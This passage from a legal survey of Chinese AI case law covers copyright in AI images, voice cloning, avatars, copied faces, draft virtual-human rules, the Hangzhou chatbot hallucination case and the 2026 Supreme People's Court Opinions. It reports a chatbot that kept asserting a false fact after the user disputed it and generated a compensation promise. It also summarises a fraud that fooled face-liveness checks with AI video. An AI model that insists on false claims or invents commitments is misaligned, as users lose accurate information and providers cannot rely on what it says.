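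| Avatar case, announced August 2025 | Two companies behind a pair of avatars | The makers' design | 15,000 yuan |

Li v. Liu matters for virtual humans because a company may generate a figure's face instead of drawing it. On 24 February 2023 Li used the image model Stable Diffusion to make a photograph-like close-up of a young woman at dusk. He chose the model, wrote prompts for what he wanted and did not want, set the parameters and adjusted the results. He posted the picture on the social platform Xiaohongshu. Four days later Liu used it to illustrate an online article after cropping out Li's watermark. The Beijing Internet Court (2025) reports in its collection of typical AI cases, *涉人工智能典型案例*, that judges tested the software during the trial and found that changing individual prompts or parameters changed the picture.

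The court concluded that the picture reflected Li's choices and taste, so it was original and Li was its author. The model could not be the author because it is not a person the law recognises as one. On this reasoning, a company that carefully develops a virtual human's face with an image generator owns the copyright in that face, much as Mofa owned the copyright in Ada's.

Another Chinese court has set a higher standard. In March 2025 the Zhangjiagang People's Court considered pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs made by Feng Runjuan with the image generator Midjourney. Feng could not reproduce the pictures from the same prompts. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) reports that the court refused copyright because it took this as a strong sign that the program, not the user, had made the design decisions.

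Being able to repeat a result is a poor test of authorship. A photographer cannot repeat a picture of a breaking wave, but still chooses where to stand and when to press the shutter. The test also depends on the software. Stable Diffusion lets users recreate a picture by fixing the random starting point, but other services may not. It is more sensible to look at what the user chose, rejected and changed, as the Beijing court did. Until the courts agree, a company that generates a virtual human would do well to keep its drafts and settings.

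The voice case concerned a real person, a voice actor named Yin. She had made a recording for a company identified only as Company A, which passed it to Company B. Company B used it to build software that read any text aloud in her voice. Company C bought this software and included it in its own product. Yin found out after hearing her voice in other people's short videos, and sued for 600,000 yuan.

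On 23 April 2024 the court held that a person's rights in their voice cover a synthetic voice if the public, or people in the relevant field, can recognise that person from its timbre, intonation and pronunciation. According to WIPO's English summary for a judges' forum (2025), Companies A and B had to pay 250,000 yuan for using the voice without permission. Companies B and C had to apologise, but Company C did not have to pay because it had bought the product at a reasonable price and had good reason to think it was authorised. No one appealed (ciplawyer.cn, *China’s first AI-generated voice infringement case upheld*, 2024).

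Meta-Guide explains that the copyright in Yin's recordings did not include permission to train an AI on her voice, because rights in a voice are separate from rights in a recording. Likewise, if the actor who moves a virtual human also speaks for it, the company would need the actor's consent before replacing them with a synthetic copy of their voice, even if it owns every recording of the figure.

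The avatar ruling is closest to the Ada case. Four organisations jointly produced two virtual figures, one with more than 4.4 million followers. Sun, a former employee of one of the organisations, sold computer models of the figures on a website. Sun argued that the model on sale showed a full body, while the claim for one avatar covered only its head. The court compared the faces, hairstyles, hair ornaments, clothing and overall style, and found the models substantially similar to the originals.

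National Law Review's *Digital Avatars are Works of Art and Protected by Copyright* (2025) describes a case in which, unlike in the Ada case, some of the footage of one avatar showed a real person's body. The court still treated the full-body image as a work of art because it reflected the avatar's design rather than the person's natural features. This suggests that a maker can film a real body without losing copyright in the character, but that would be harder to argue if viewers could recognise the person.

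The court found the website not liable after considering its type of service, how far it interfered with the content, whether it profited directly, and how well known the avatars and the disputed models were. The site had argued that the avatars were too obscure for it to notice the infringement. The Hangzhou platform in the LoRA case could not plausibly argue the same about Ultraman.

In the voice case, the court awarded 250,000 yuan after considering the prices of similar products and how often people had played the synthetic voice, so the award reflected a widely used commercial product. The avatar court, which awarded 15,000 yuan, said it was deciding only the rights in the artwork, and that avatars can carry other rights too. The difference between the awards therefore does not show that Chinese courts rank a person's voice above a company's design.

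When a virtual human resembles a real person, the copyright owner's rights can conflict with that person's. Under Article 1019 of the Civil Code, the copyright owner of a portrait may not use or publish it without the consent of the person it shows, unless the law provides otherwise. A company could therefore own the copyright in a digital copy of an actor and still need the actor's consent to use it. The Beijing court has separately held that creating or using a real person's AI-generated virtual image without permission infringes their personality rights, in a case that National Law Review lists among its typical cases.

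### Copied faces

Recent disputes about copied faces mostly concern short dramas, serials in brief episodes that people watch on their phones. Producers give an AI-generated character an actor's face or a blend of several actors' faces. 郑 (2026), in *AI “盗脸”，不能只靠事后追责*, reports that the Beijing Internet Court does not require an exact match in such cases if the general public or a particular group can recognise the person.

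That standard also protects people who are not famous. The drama *桃花簪* (roughly, "The Peach Blossom Hairpin") took facial features from social media photographs of a blogger and a model, using the blogger's for a greedy character and the model's for a violent villain. The blogger settled before trial, and the model's case was still pending in November 2026. People who know the model could recognise the face even if most viewers could not, and the villain's conduct may also harm the model's reputation.

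In March 2026, the Beijing Internet Court concluded a likeness case brought by the actress Dilraba. More recently, the actress Zhao Liying's suit against a short-drama platform operator went to trial in an ordinary Beijing court, the Mentougou District People's Court. More of these cases will probably start in ordinary courts, because the November 2025 reform removed traditional online torts from the internet courts' jurisdiction.

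The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, not the Internet Court, issued a recent face-swap ruling. Two men, Zhang and Wang, collected strangers' photographs, phone numbers and identity details from a foreign social media app. They used AI to turn the photographs into videos of people nodding and blinking, movements that many apps use to check that a live person is present. They installed a virtual camera on a phone so that a shopping platform received the fake video when it turned on the camera. They logged into other people's accounts this way and sold the delivery addresses and shopping-basket details they found. They also passed identity checks for paying customers.

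The court held that the men had infringed many people's personal information rights and harmed the public interest. *能点头、会眨眼，却不是真人！* (马, 于 and 王, 2026) quotes Ye Yongqing, a judge's assistant, as saying that the court could not assess such conduct by individual losses alone. The case differs from a likeness claim because the main harm came from what the fake face gave access to, and victims cannot change their faces as they could a stolen password.

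### The draft rules on digital virtual humans

On 3 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, published draft Management Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services, with comments open until 6 May. The measures were still a draft on 5 August, when 陈 (2026), a law professor at Nankai University, called in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* for their prompt adoption. No final version appears to have followed by early December. Separate measures on human-like AI interaction took effect on 15 July 2026, but according to Xinhua (2026), they cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions.

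The draft's definition of a virtual human covers both figures moved by a person and figures moved by software, so the rules would apply regardless of the distinction that shaped the Ada ruling. Providers would have to show a prominent "digital human" label for as long as the figure is on display. They would need a person's consent to model a figure on that person's likeness or voice, and separate consent to use sensitive personal information such as facial data. The draft would also ban using virtual humans to defeat face or voice recognition.

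Much of the draft repeats existing duties. Since September 2025 China has required AI-generated content to carry visible labels and hidden ones that software can read. The Supreme People's Court's 2026 Opinions also treat unauthorised, recognisable digital replicas as an infringement of personality rights, as 第一财经 reports. The draft would add a label that stays on screen throughout, and would divide duties among technical suppliers, service providers, users and the platforms that distribute the content.

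According to 陈, responsibility is divided between providers and users by actual control, so whoever really operates the figure is ultimately responsible. This principle is easy to apply to Ada, which moved only when Mofa's actor did. It is harder to apply when a shop rents a software-driven presenter from a provider, writes its sales script and leaves it to answer customers overnight. Both have some control, because the shop sets what the presenter is supposed to sell and the provider controls the model that generates its answers.

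## Is an AI company liable when its chatbot gets facts wrong?

According to the Hangzhou Internet Court, an AI company is usually not liable for a false answer if it warned users clearly and took the precautions normal in its industry. The court reached this view in China's first lawsuit over a hallucination, a false statement that a generative model presents as fact. It published the result on 29 December 2025, and neither side appealed.

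Early commentaries are based on a summary that the court posted on its WeChat account. The judgment was still unpublished on 11 February 2026, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026).

### The promise of 100,000 yuan

A man surnamed Liang signed up for a general-purpose chatbot in March 2025. On 29 June he asked it about applying to a university and got false information about a campus. He objected, but the chatbot kept replying that the campus existed, and it generated a promise of 100,000 yuan in compensation if the information was wrong. Liang then pasted in admissions information from the university's website. The next reply stated that the earlier information was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court (宋 and 吴, 2026, *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*). He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

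Liang argued that the false answer had misled him and that the promise bound the company. The court gave four reasons why the promise bound nobody:

- An AI is not a person in law, so it cannot make a promise of its own or act as the company's agent, representative or messenger.
- The company had not used the model as a tool for setting or conveying its own intentions.
- Neither common opinion nor business practice yet makes it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise.
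- Nothing showed that the company had ever agreed to be bound by what the model generated.

The AI's lack of legal status is not enough to decide the question, because a vending machine has no legal status either and its owner must still honour its sales. The other three reasons matter more, and they depend on the facts. For example, if a shop set up a chatbot to quote its refund terms, a customer could plausibly argue that the shop was using it to convey its intentions and that relying on the quote was reasonable.

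### Fault or product liability?

The court followed the Interim Measures and classed the chatbot as a service rather than a product under the Product Quality Law. Fault liability therefore applied, so Liang had to prove that the company had been careless.

It again gave four reasons. First, a general chatbot has no specific purpose, and there are no workable standards for inspecting its quality. Second, the information it generates is not usually highly dangerous in the sense of the Civil Code. Third, the provider cannot foresee or control the answers well enough. Fourth, liability without fault might burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry.

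Xiao Wan (肖芄), who heads the court's cross-border trade division, defended the choice of fault liability over strict liability in a comment published with Song and Wu's account. Xiao argued that a traditional product has a fixed form, known functions and a known range of risks, whereas a chatbot responds to open-ended instructions and never gives exactly the same output twice. In Xiao's view, strict liability could discourage innovation at this early stage. Fault liability is more flexible, Xiao wrote, because judges can raise or lower the standard of care as the technology changes.

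There is a good case for holding AI companies liable without proof of carelessness. The fact that chatbots are not highly dangerous seems irrelevant, since a producer is liable for a defective kettle, and kettles are not highly dangerous either. Lack of control is not a convincing excuse. A bottling plant cannot foresee which bottle will burst, but product liability still makes it pay, because it profits from the sales and can spread the cost over all its customers. An injured user would also struggle to prove carelessness, since the evidence is on the company's servers.

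The chilling effect is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Most wrong answers cause no loss that anyone could prove, so strict liability might cost providers less than Xiao fears. Defining a defect is a more serious problem for product liability. Every general chatbot makes some mistakes, so a court would have to decide how many are too many. It would probably ask what a sensible developer could have prevented, which is close to asking about fault.

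Scholars have proposed ways to deal with the problem of proof without making a provider liable for every error. 朱 (2026), in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*, would presume fault when a company that processes personal information generates false information about someone, so the company would have to show that it was careful. Ordinary fault liability would apply in other cases. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, keeps fault liability but adds transparency duties and rules on disclosing evidence to lighten the victim's burden.

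Liang's claim would probably have failed under product liability too, because he could not show any loss.

### The three duties

The court said that a provider's duty of care changes with the technology and the way people use it. It then set out three duties for the present:

| Duty | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Illegal content | Strictly review output for toxic, harmful or illegal material |
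| Warnings | Tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, and warn them at the time when a question involves major interests |
| Accuracy | Use the measures common in the industry to make answers more reliable |

One such accuracy measure is retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches outside sources, such as web pages, for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model along with the question. The model can then draw on those passages as well as on its training. This reduces errors but does not eliminate them, because the search may miss the right page or the model may misread it.

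Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explained the scheme by distinguishing duties of result from duties of conduct. A person under a duty of result is at fault if they don't achieve the result, however hard they tried, while a person under a duty of conduct only has to take reasonable steps. In Cheng's reading, keeping out illegal content is a duty of result, and accuracy is a duty of conduct.

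The part about accuracy fits the Interim Measures, which require providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy but do not require them to guarantee it. The part about illegal content is more contestable. The court spoke of a duty of strict review, and a company could review its output strictly and still miss something. On Cheng's reading, the company would still be at fault, which comes close to strict liability.

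### Why Liang lost

Liang said that because of the error, he missed a chance to apply and spent money checking the facts and pursuing his claim. These losses were purely economic, so the company could be liable only if it had breached one of its duties, the court held. If the chatbot had injured him or damaged his reputation, the harm itself could have indicated that the conduct was unlawful.

The court found no breach. The company had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and prominently on the chat screen, and it used retrieval-augmented generation. According to CTILS, the company had also completed the required national security filings and had several layers of safeguards.

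Liang's claim also failed on loss and causation. He had no evidence that he had missed a chance to apply. He had noticed the mistake during the conversation, and the court found that the false answer had not materially affected his decision.

The result seems right, but the court set a low standard for accuracy. It required only average reliability for the market, so if every company leaves a known weakness unfixed, none is at fault. A stricter judge might have asked why a system with access to outside sources kept repeating a claim that the user had disputed and that it could have corrected using the university's own website.

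Xue Jun, a legal scholar quoted by 浙江法治报 in April 2026, thought it unrealistic and unreasonable to hold developers responsible for the accuracy of everything their models generate. He added that this did not excuse them from their duties, including the duty to warn.

### Medical advice, companionship and real harm

The court expected providers of medical, counselling and companion chatbot services, which can affect life or mental health, to meet higher technical requirements and take special steps to protect users. As 孙 (2026) explains in *规则转译*, medical and financial uses raise the provider's duty of care, but liability still depends on fault.

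If a medical chatbot told a patient to take the wrong dose and the patient fell ill, the patient would have a much stronger claim than Liang. The harm would be a bodily injury rather than purely economic loss, and medical records could prove it. A general notice that answers may be wrong would probably not be enough, because the court wanted an explicit warning at the moment a user asks a risky question. If the chatbot gave such a warning and the patient ignored it, causation would be hard to prove.

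The three duties fit companion chatbots less well. Encouragement or dependence may harm a user in distress even if the chatbot says nothing false, so improving accuracy would not help much in such cases. CTILS leaves open what extra safeguards providers owe to children, elderly people and other vulnerable users when a hallucination causes mental harm or death.

A court has held at least one Chinese provider liable after its AI invented a criminal charge, a case that 姜 (2026) compares with Liang's in *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任*. A false accusation damages a person's reputation, which Chinese law protects more strongly than an applicant's time.

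### Fake reviews and false detections

Providers are in a weaker position when they sell false content. In a case reported in May 2026, two companies ran a writing tool that generated posts in the style of a well-known social media platform, including product recommendations and travel guides. With one click, users got several hundred words, ready to publish, praising products that possibly no one had tried. Paid membership cost from 40 to 168 yuan.

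*AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held the scheme to be unfair competition and ordered the companies to pay the platform 100,000 yuan. The court reasoned that the platform had spent years and a lot of money building a collection of authentic recommendations, and that the law protects the resulting competitive advantage. The companies called their service a neutral tool. Zhang Zongbin, an assistant judge, answered that even if a technology is neutral, the way it is used may not be, and that it matters whom a service targets.

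Targeting also explains why this claim succeeded while the unfair competition claim in the Hangzhou Ultraman case failed. The writing tool advertised posts that matched one platform's tone, whereas the platform in the Ultraman case had not aimed its service at the character.

Zhang said that providers should tell users about the limits of AI content, forbid them to use it to publish false information, and comply with the rules of specific platforms. The last point goes quite far because it gives one company's private rules some force against outsiders. Jiang names only the Intermediate Court, which hears appeals from several courts, so the original ruling may not have come from the Hangzhou Internet Court.

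Software can also be wrong about whether something is AI-generated. The Beijing Internet Court has held that when a platform's automated system identifies a user's content as AI-made, the platform must explain the result. Putting the burden on the platform is sensible because someone who typed a short post by hand usually has no drafts to prove it, while the platform chose the detector and can find out how it works.

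### The Supreme People's Court's 2026 Opinions

The Supreme People's Court's national guidance of September 2026 (the 2026 Opinions) covers many of these questions and took effect on the day of its release. Zhao's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* and Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's AI Policy Document* both classify the Opinions as a judicial policy document, which is neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation. The Opinions create no new law, but they guide judges throughout China, so they carry much more practical weight than a Hangzhou typical case.

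| Subject | Rule in the 2026 Opinions | Relation to the internet courts' rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of liability (Article 3) | Fault, unless a statute provides otherwise | Adopts the Hangzhou hallucination ruling |
| Digital replicas (Article 4) | Consent for a recognisable likeness or voice | Adopts the Beijing voice ruling; narrower wording on likeness |
| Personal information in training (Article 6) | Reasonable use of public information is generally allowed | Adds a rule; does not decide copyright |
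| Output that harms a person's reputation or privacy (Article 7) | Provider must act after notice | Adds a notice procedure to Hangzhou's duties |
| Copyright infringement by AI output | Liability depends on control and duty of care | Close to the Hangzhou Ultraman ruling; does not settle the difference with Guangzhou |
| Open-source software | Possible exemption for free, documented code | Adds a rule |
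| Copyright in AI output, and training on protected works | None | Leaves both open |

Under Article 3, judges assessing fault consider how people use the system, how autonomous and transparent it is, what risks it poses, and what the parties did or could have done to prevent harm. This is close to Hangzhou's adjustable duty of care, but the article does not include the court's three duties. Physical products are treated differently. 孙 explains that a self-driving car falls under product liability because it can injure people directly, while generative AI mainly produces information. This reason for the distinction is neater than most of those the Hangzhou court gave, but it is less persuasive for a chatbot that gives medical advice.

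Article 7 covers AI output that harms a person's reputation, privacy or other personality rights. The victim notifies the provider, giving preliminary evidence and their real identity, and the provider is liable if it does not promptly stop generating the content. A user who maliciously prompted the AI to produce the content is liable too, and the provider may also have to block the prompts.

Zhou Jiahai, who heads the Supreme People's Court's research office, justified the notice rule by saying that providers cannot predict, review and intercept every output, but can act once someone tells them about a problem (程, 2026, *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*). The rule adapts the safe harbour for websites. A website's operator deletes a page at a given address, but a chatbot's answer has no address and does not exist until someone asks for it. The victim therefore no longer has to supply a link, as 孙 notes.

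Stopping a model from repeating a claim is harder than deleting a page. The model can make the same accusation in different words, and a filter that blocks a person's name also blocks true statements about them. The operator in the Guangzhou Ultraman case had a similar problem when its keyword filter missed other words for the character.

A company can sometimes be liable before anyone notifies it of a problem. 姜 reports that the Supreme People's Court's adjudication committee was unwilling to let companies profit without responsibility. The committee said courts could still apply Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which covers users' infringements that a provider should have noticed, as in the Hangzhou Ultraman case. It is less clear how that article would help someone defamed by a model's spontaneous output before anybody complained.

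Article 7 would not have helped Liang, because the false answer concerned a university campus and did not harm his personality rights. A claim like his still depends on Article 3, and the Hangzhou ruling remains the most detailed guide to that article.

Article 4 applies almost the same criteria as the Beijing voice ruling to anyone who trains an AI on a person's voice without consent and imitates it recognisably. For names and likenesses, the article covers anyone who generates a recognisable figure and then uses or publishes it. The Beijing Internet Court had also found creating such a figure unlawful, so someone who makes a replica and keeps it private may be better off under the national wording. Close relatives can sue over unauthorised replicas of the dead.

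Under Article 8, victims can seek an injunction before a judgment if delay would cause damage that is hard to repair. 刘 (2026), in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, gives the example of someone whose face appears in a fabricated sexual video. The court can order the user to stop and the platform or AI provider to take measures.

A company is not exempt from copyright liability merely because an AI generated the infringing work. Judges consider the company's business model, its part in generating the content, who supplied the training data, what precautions it took and how much it earned. The Hangzhou court weighed most of these factors in the Ultraman case. The Guangzhou court held that a service directly infringes when it generates an image of Ultraman from a typed name, but these factors do not settle that question.

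The rules on proof may have a greater practical effect. 刘 reports that a copyright owner must first show that the content is AI-generated and substantially similar to the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model works. Owners had rarely been able to obtain this evidence. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, advises providers to keep incident logs and dated versions of their warnings, which would also help in a dispute like the hallucination case.

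Developers may generally train models on personal information that is already lawfully public if the use is reasonable and the person has not clearly refused. If the use would significantly affect the person, the law requires consent. These rules do not determine whether developers may copy copyrighted works. A blogger's post, for example, can contain personal information and also be protected by copyright, and permission to use the information does not include permission to copy the text.

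Opinion was too divided for the drafters to cover training on copyrighted works or decide whether AI output can have copyright. Other judges may therefore follow the Beijing ruling on the Stable Diffusion picture and the Hangzhou court's remarks about training, but they do not have to. 姜 reports that the Supreme People's Court plans to guide judges through reference cases and answers to their questions before it makes a rule.

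A court may excuse a developer that provides "some code modules" for AI software free and open-source, if the developer has publicly explained their functions and safety risks. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University told 央视新闻, in *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), that the exemption makes sense because such developers charge nothing and cannot control what others build. Wu would limit an exemption to fully open, non-commercial systems.

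Chinese AI companies may not qualify yet. The lawyer You Yunting (游) checked the licences of several leading open models, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, and found general disclaimers but no account of functions or risks. In *最高院出台新规*, 游 (2026) expects companies to rewrite these licences. The explanation may not need to be in the licence, however, since the article requires it to be public and a developer could put it in a technical report. The words "some code modules" are a bigger worry for these companies, because a complete trained model is arguably much more than that.
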